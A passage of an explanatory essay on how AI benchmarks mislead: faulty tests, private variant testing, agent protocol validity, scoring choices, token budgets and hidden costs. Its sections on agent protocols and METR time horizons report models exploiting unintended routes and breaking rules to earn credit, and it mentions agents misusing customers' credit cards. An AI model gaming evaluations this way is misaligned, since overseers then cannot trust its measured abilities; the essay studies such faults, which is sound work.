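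*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a repaired version. After an automatic audit, 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding which of the reported faults were real, and people tested each repair by solving the task again without seeing the official solution. The new version has 642 tasks, and systems score between 87.2% and 99.4%. Some of these systems may be newer than the one that scored 80.3%, but the results suggest that the faults had lowered scores. On 51 especially hard tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, so these tasks separate the systems much better.

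*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified that found problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. Removing those tasks raised average scores by 9.9% and changed the rankings. Unlike the ImageNet scores, these results were therefore unreliable even for comparing systems. *Coding Agents Have Converged* also tested 29 pairs of leading entries and found that the benchmark couldn't reliably show which entry was better in any pair.

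The remedy depends on whether a fault was in the benchmark from the start or came from later use.

| Fault | When it arises | Effect on scores | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct work | When someone writes the test | Too low | Mark failed answers again |
| Tests accept incorrect work | When someone writes the test | Too high | Mark passed answers again |
| The test measures another ability | When someone designs the test | Too high or too low | Compare with other tests |
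| Test items leak | After publication | Too high | Write new items |
| Developers tune for the test | Once the score matters to them | Too high | Use different tasks |
| Too few hard tasks remain | As systems improve | Differences disappear | Calculate the margin of error |

A test that accepts some incorrect work may do little harm until developers train a system to pass it. The system may then learn to produce the kind of incorrect work that the test accepts.

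Replacing old tasks removes known leaks but doesn't guarantee that the new ones are sound. *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, for example, uses tasks that experts wrote for the benchmark rather than tasks collected from public projects, so the official solutions can't have been on the web beforehand. But it also needs newly written marking rules, which can be as faulty as the old tests.

### Testing many versions in private

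Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask their own questions, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues argued that the system favored large companies, which could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. They identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed some of the study's figures and said that testing before release was open to every developer.

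Both sides could be right about the rules, because the rules can allow everyone to test 27 versions even if only some can afford to. The highest-rated of 27 equally good versions will look better than it is, because the top score among many noisy ones is partly luck. This error disappears if the rating uses only votes cast after the release.

New votes don't remove the effect of tuning, however. If visitors really do like some versions of a model more than others, private tests help a company find the one they like best. That version should keep its advantage in later votes, so its rating will accurately measure what visitors prefer. How well the rating also measures ability depends on how often visitors prefer the more capable answer, and more votes of the same kind can't show how often they do.

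### Protocol validity for agents

Agents can search the web, open files and run programs during a test, so the questions and marking are only part of what determines their scores. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a test's protocol valid if an agent can't earn the score without the ability the test is meant to measure. The protocol includes everything the agent can see and do, and how the test gives credit. It can therefore be invalid even if every question is new and every official answer is correct.

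They measure the effect as:

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended)

*S*(exploit) is the score an agent gets through the unintended route, and *S*(intended) is its score on the same task without that route. If an agent scores 0.9 with the route and 0.4 without it, the difference, *G*, is 0.5.

Shao and colleagues used an AI model to examine records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. They counted a run only if an unintended route had affected the credit it received, so a run in which the agent opened a forbidden file but didn't use it didn't count. On 53 runs that people had also labelled, the model flagged 29 of the 38 it should have and wrongly flagged 2 others.

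The audit flagged 67.0% of runs on Frontier Science, a set of research problems, and 24 of 36 on AutoLab, but at most 21.7% on any other benchmark and none on five of them. The Frontier Science figure covers only the 494 successful runs out of 960, so the audit flagged about a third of all attempts there. The figures for five other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, come from runs that Shao and colleagues had selected because they looked suspicious, so those figures may not represent all runs.

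On part of Frontier Science, runs that closely followed the published source of a problem averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403. The benchmark therefore measured skill at finding published answers as well as working them out. Finding answers is useful for a research assistant, so the score could be valid for judging one, but it isn't valid evidence that the system can solve a problem nobody has solved before.

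In the five cases where Shao and colleagues could calculate *G*, it ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. The largest value came from a scoring fault that gave full marks to an empty submission, so the agent needed no strategy. These cases show how large the error can be, but don't establish its typical size.

### One model with three time horizons

Even a careful tester sometimes has to choose how to score a run in which the model broke the rules. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR gave estimates of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

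In an invented example, a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 50 hours. It completes 6 properly, fails 6 and breaks the rules on 8.

| Treatment of the 8 runs | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 6 of 20 (30%) | Less than 50 hours |
| Leave them out | 6 of 12 (50%) | 50 hours |
| Count them as successes | 14 of 20 (70%) | More than 50 hours |

A moderate change in the success rate can change the time horizon a lot if the rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer. This helps explain why METR's highest estimate is about 24 times its lowest. Testing the model on more tasks would reduce the effect of chance, but the estimate would still depend on the choice of scoring rule.

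Counting these runs as failures makes sense for someone who wants to know how much work the model will complete as instructed. But it may underestimate what the model could do within the rules, because the model might have solved some of those tasks properly. Leaving these runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. If it mostly broke the rules on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve, leaving these runs out makes it look more capable than it is. Running the same tasks again after closing the unintended route would give a better estimate, and this is how Shao and colleagues suggest measuring *S*(intended).

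## When is an efficiency measure better than a plain score?

An efficiency measure is better than a plain score for finding out why a system did well or whether it is worth its price. A plain score is better for finding out whether a system can do something at all, as in tests for dangerous abilities, provided the tester allows a large enough budget.

### The case for controlling cost

Chollet's argument that developers can buy skill also applies to computation during a test. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so an agent that keeps trying will solve more problems even if its design is no better. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system. It solved close to 0% of its test problems without retries, more than 15% with 1,000 retries and more than 30% with a million.

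Kapoor and colleagues looked for the same effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with example tests. Several research groups had reported high scores for agents with elaborate designs. LDB debugs its code step by step, LATS explores alternative solutions, and Reflexion comments on its mistakes before trying again. Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with three much simpler methods. "Retry" prompts GPT-4 for a program and, if the program fails the example tests, prompts it again, up to five times. "Warming" does the same but adds slightly more randomness each time. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. They ran every agent five times and averaged the results.

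| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, asked once | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB ranks first by accuracy, but its lead over warming is far smaller than the variation between runs, and it costs 2.6 times as much. LATS costs 55 times as much as warming and scores lower. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that researchers should control for cost even if they care only about good designs, because otherwise they may credit planning or debugging with a gain that comes from repeated attempts. The elaborate methods might do better on harder problems, so the comparison doesn't show that planning and debugging are useless. HumanEval's problems are easy by current standards, and an agent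 can use its example tests to decide when to retry.

A buyer can also mix two agents. Using warming on about three-quarters of the problems and escalation on the rest would score about 91.2% for the price of asking GPT-4 once. Kapoor and colleagues therefore leave the single GPT-4 query off their cost frontier, although no individual agent in the table beats it on both accuracy and cost.

"AI Agents That Matter" recommends measuring cost in dollars for buyers but not for researchers who study models, because prices change and large companies can run models more cheaply. Substitutes for price can mislead buyers. When Mistral released a new model, it compared models by active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. By that measure, its older Mixtral 8x7B looked about as expensive as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for it.

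### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Several of the same researchers, based at Princeton University, then built a leaderboard that reports cost with every score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000. Running them in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours.

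Higher spending often did not improve accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website lists two agents that both scored 9.2%, one for $111.11 and the other for $1.74. On Online Mind2Web, where agents use real websites, one agent scored 42.3% for $171 and another scored 40.0% for $1,577. The paper attributes this ninefold cost gap to the harness, but the two agents also used different models, so the harness may account for only part of it.

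Another comparison tested the same models in two kinds of harness. Harnesses built for a single benchmark scored higher than a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 cases, but they also cost more in 20 of 24. A buyer with many kinds of work might accept the lower score to avoid building a harness for each.

The researchers also used language models to search the records of the runs, and found harms that neither accuracy nor price measures, such as some agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. An agent that gives no answer and one that leaks a customer's card details both score zero, although the leak could cost far more than the run.

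The leaderboard's results depended on its choice of harness. On CORE-Bench, the best score by any model in the researchers' harness was 51.1%, in a run that cost $412. Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, then submitted Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It scored 77.8% for $87, and 95.5% after people corrected grading errors. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the Princeton team took three days to validate the result and then declared the benchmark solved. The original harness had understated the model's ability, and no one could have learned this from the cost figures.

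The choice of harness doesn't always matter so much. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) measured time horizons for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and found that the companies' own tools did no better than METR's simpler harnesses.

The leaderboard has since grown to 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. According to Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, the leaderboard's prices leave out discounts for cached input, so they can be well above what a customer would pay. Other projects have adopted the approach, including *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, which reports quality and cost for agents that have to handle many kinds of job.

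### How a low budget hides ability

Critics of low budgets and efficiency rankings argue that a system's effect on the world depends on what it can do at any price someone will pay. A company will use an expensive agent if a person would cost more. A criminal group may accept hundreds of failed attempts for one successful break-in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published much of the evidence on what happens when testers raise the budget.

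Long tasks need more computation, so a fixed limit affects them most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent typically needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Suppose a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens and a ten-hour task needs 20 million. With a limit of 2.5 million, every agent fails the ten-hour task, even those that could finish it with more tokens. In AISI's tests, no model with fewer than 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

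The token limit also affects estimates of progress. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, this rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in the set takes about 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation. Across models released over a year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If task length doubled every five months at the small budget, it would double about every three months at the large one.

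McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They gave each model more tokens than usual, summarized its earlier work when the record grew too long, and let it submit up to 999 answers. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
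|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

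The small gains on the two software benchmarks are weak evidence that computation is unimportant there, because the usual budgets were already large and the new ones were less than twice as high. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on software tasks rose by about 25%. HealthBench is stronger evidence of a limit, because a budget 625 times as large added almost nothing. The gains in mathematics and on the exam differed greatly between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

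Some of the gains also rely on help that users may not have. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. Repeated answers added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even without feedback, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. Feedback is realistic in a cybersecurity test, because an attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, but someone who asks a hard question because they don't know the answer can't provide it. For that use, the higher score overstates how well the model would do, because it depends on feedback that isn't counted as a resource.

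Efficiency measures could also miss much of the progress between generations of models. McFadyen and colleagues compared how many tasks each model could solve, how reliably it solved them and how many tokens it needed on six benchmarks. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six and solved them more reliably on five, but they needed significantly fewer tokens on only four. On FrontierMath, for example, newer models solved many more problems but did not clearly use fewer tokens.

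AISI itself limits models to 2.5 million tokens in its main cybersecurity series so that results stay comparable with those of older models. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI says success rates without the limit are too high to calculate time horizons. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks in the series. Results under such a low limit don't show what a well-funded attacker could do.

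### What counts as affordable

A large token budget can cost little money. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes runs with a limit of 50 million tokens that cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. About 8% of the tasks could be solved only with 10 to 50 million tokens. A person who earns $50 an hour would cost $700 for a 14-hour task, so a tester who stops at 2.5 million tokens to save a few dollars may miss work that is well worth paying for.

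But the returns diminish. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points, so each further point costs more than the last. To decide where to stop, the security company Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In this invented example, an agent makes 100 attempts at a set of hard tasks:

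| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $100 | $50 |
| $5 | 25 | $450 | $18 |
| $20 | 40 | $1,425 | $36 |

Cost per success is high with a budget of $1 per attempt because nearly every attempt runs out of money. It rises again at $20 because the 60 failures each use the full amount. AISI suggests finding the budget with the lowest cost per success, here $5, to avoid overspending. That is good advice for a buyer with plenty of other tasks for the agent, but a safety test that stopped at $5 would miss 15 of the 40 successes reached at $20. Those 15 cost an extra $65 each on average, which an attacker would pay if a break-in were worth $1,000.

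A curve of success against cost serves both purposes. McFadyen and colleagues point out that its upper end shows what well-funded groups could do and its lower end what people with little money could do. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of agents that attack or defend computer systems, obtains such a curve from a single set of runs. The agents aren't told their budget, so the researchers can count how many tasks each had solved at any level of spending. But an agent told it had only $1 might work differently, so the curve could understate what it can do on a small budget.

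Prices also fall, so more of the curve becomes affordable. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. If that continued, a task that costs $500 today would cost $50 to $100 next year. A safety test should therefore include budgets that most users can't afford now.

### Costs that move out of sight

An efficiency measure can make a system look efficient by leaving out earlier work. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate the predictions of a larger, already trained model, the teacher. The student learns more from each token than it would from ordinary text, because the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token.

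Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the computation involved. With a common approximation in place of their more exact count, it is:

total = 6*N*ₛ*D*ₛ + 2*N*ₜ*D*ₛ + 6*N*ₜ*D*ₜ

*N*ₛ and *N*ₜ are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and *D*ₛ and *D*ₜ are the numbers of tokens used to train them. The first term covers the student's training, the second covers the teacher's predictions for the student's text, and the third covers the teacher's training.

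Suppose a student model with 1 billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens. Its teacher has 5 billion parameters and also trained on 100 billion tokens. Training a model of the student's size directly would take 400 billion tokens to reach the same score. The figures below are invented and are in units of 10²⁰ operations per small model.

| What the measure counts | Distilled model | Directly trained model | Cheaper |
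|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 6 | 24 | Distilled |
| Also the teacher's predictions | 16 | 24 | Distilled |
| Also the teacher's training, for one student | 46 | 24 | Direct |
| The same, with the teacher shared by 3 students | 26 | 24 | Direct |
| The same, with the teacher shared by 4 students | 23.5 | 24 | Distilled |
| The same, with the teacher shared by 10 students | 19 | 24 | Distilled |

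The distilled model looks four times as efficient if the measure leaves out the teacher, but about half as efficient if it includes everything. The distilled model moves ahead again when four students share the teacher's training, or three if the developer saves the teacher's predictions and all the students learn from the same text.

Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. They fitted equations to the results to predict the best model each approach could produce with a given amount of computation. When a developer had to train a teacher for just one student, direct training always gave the better model. When the teacher already existed or had other uses, distillation was better up to a certain amount of computation, beyond which direct training matched it. That amount was higher for larger students.

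A buyer can ignore the resources used to train the teacher, as with any other training. Someone estimating the total energy used by a family of models should count the teacher's energy once and divide it among them. But sharing the teacher doesn't improve a student's efficiency under Chollet's formula, because each student receives just as much information from the teacher no matter how many other students there are.

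The measured cost can leave out tuning in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues searched for shorter prompts for an agent that answers questions from Wikipedia. With GPT-3.5, the new prompts cut the cost per question by 53% at similar accuracy, but the agent had to answer 1,350 questions before the savings covered the cost of the search. The test had only 200 questions, so the developer had spent more in total by the end of it. A leaderboard that counted only the cost of running the test would still show a large saving.

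The test's format can also hide costs. In NovelQA, a model gets all the questions about a novel at once, so it reads the book only once. Real users tend to ask one question at a time, and the model must then process the whole book again for each. Kapoor and colleagues compared a model that reads the whole book with a system that looks up only the relevant passages. The two were about equally accurate, but the lookup system cost half as much in NovelQA's format and less than a twentieth as much when the questions came separately.

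### Comparing test designs

Recording resource use doesn't stop benchmark-specific tuning and can even reward it, so testers need other protections. STeP, an agent that used hand-written rules for particular websites, led the WebArena benchmark with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. One rule found a user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the site's address. This rule probably saves tokens too, because the model doesn't have to search for the page, but it fails if the site changes its addresses.

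| Design | What it makes harder | Main drawback | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several targets or a whole cost curve | Building for one target | There may be no single winner | In use |
| Private or newly made tasks | Memorizing answers or writing rules for known tasks | New tasks take work and may differ in difficulty | Tested |
| A target chosen after entries close | Stopping at a known score | Luck affects the ranking | Apparently only proposed |
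| Charging for tuning | Buying a score by trying many settings | Testers can't see private work | Tested for automatic tuning |
| Independent reruns | Errors and lucky results | High cost, and a poor harness understates ability | Tested |

AISI and the Princeton team have shown that whole cost curves are practical. These curves also reduce the incentive to build a system that does well at only one point on the curve. But publicity may still go to whoever has the highest score, in which case that incentive changes little.

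Private tasks work only if they differ from the public ones in ways that test the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. For example, a benchmark of general skill at using the web should have private tasks on unfamiliar websites, not new questions about the websites in the public tasks. Kapoor and colleagues judged 17 agent benchmarks by this standard and found that only five had suitable private tasks or planned to add them. Seven had no private tasks and no stated plan to add any.

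Organizers could keep engineers from stopping at a known level by choosing the target after entries close. A system that levels off at 85% could win a contest with a published target of 80%. If the organizers drew the target at random between 75% and 95% after the deadline, the system would fail half the time. DAWNBench, MLPerf and the NanoGPT speedrun all announced their targets in advance. With a random target, entrants would have to keep training without knowing where to stop, and results from different years would be hard to compare. Organizers could reduce the role of luck by recording each entry's whole training curve and averaging its results over many targets.

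A benchmark can count tuning time when a program does the tuning, and AlgoPerf does this in one of its divisions. Counting it is much harder when engineers do the tuning over several months, because organizers would have to trust the entrants' own records. MLPerf avoids this problem by letting entrants borrow one another's settings, but that works only if entrants run the same kind of model and disclose what they did.

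Independent reruns have revealed errors that the other designs would miss. Kapoor and colleagues reran published agents five times and found that many of the reported scores were higher than the best of the five. The developers of LATS and STeP had also marked some incorrect answers as correct. But reruns are expensive. At a limit of $4 per task, running an agent once on all of SWE-bench's more than 2,000 tasks could cost over $8,000. The Princeton team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on one benchmark because running it would have cost about $20,000.

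*DeltaSelect* (2026) tries to lower this cost by choosing a fixed set of informative tasks that fits a given budget. This helps developers check whether a change improved an agent. In a public contest, entrants could tune for a small fixed set more easily, so the organizers would have to keep it private or replace it regularly.

Most of these trials show that a design is workable, but not that it changes what engineers do. To test whether it does, organizers could run the same contest with two groups of entrants, tell only one group the target, and compare both groups' systems on tasks that neither group had seen.
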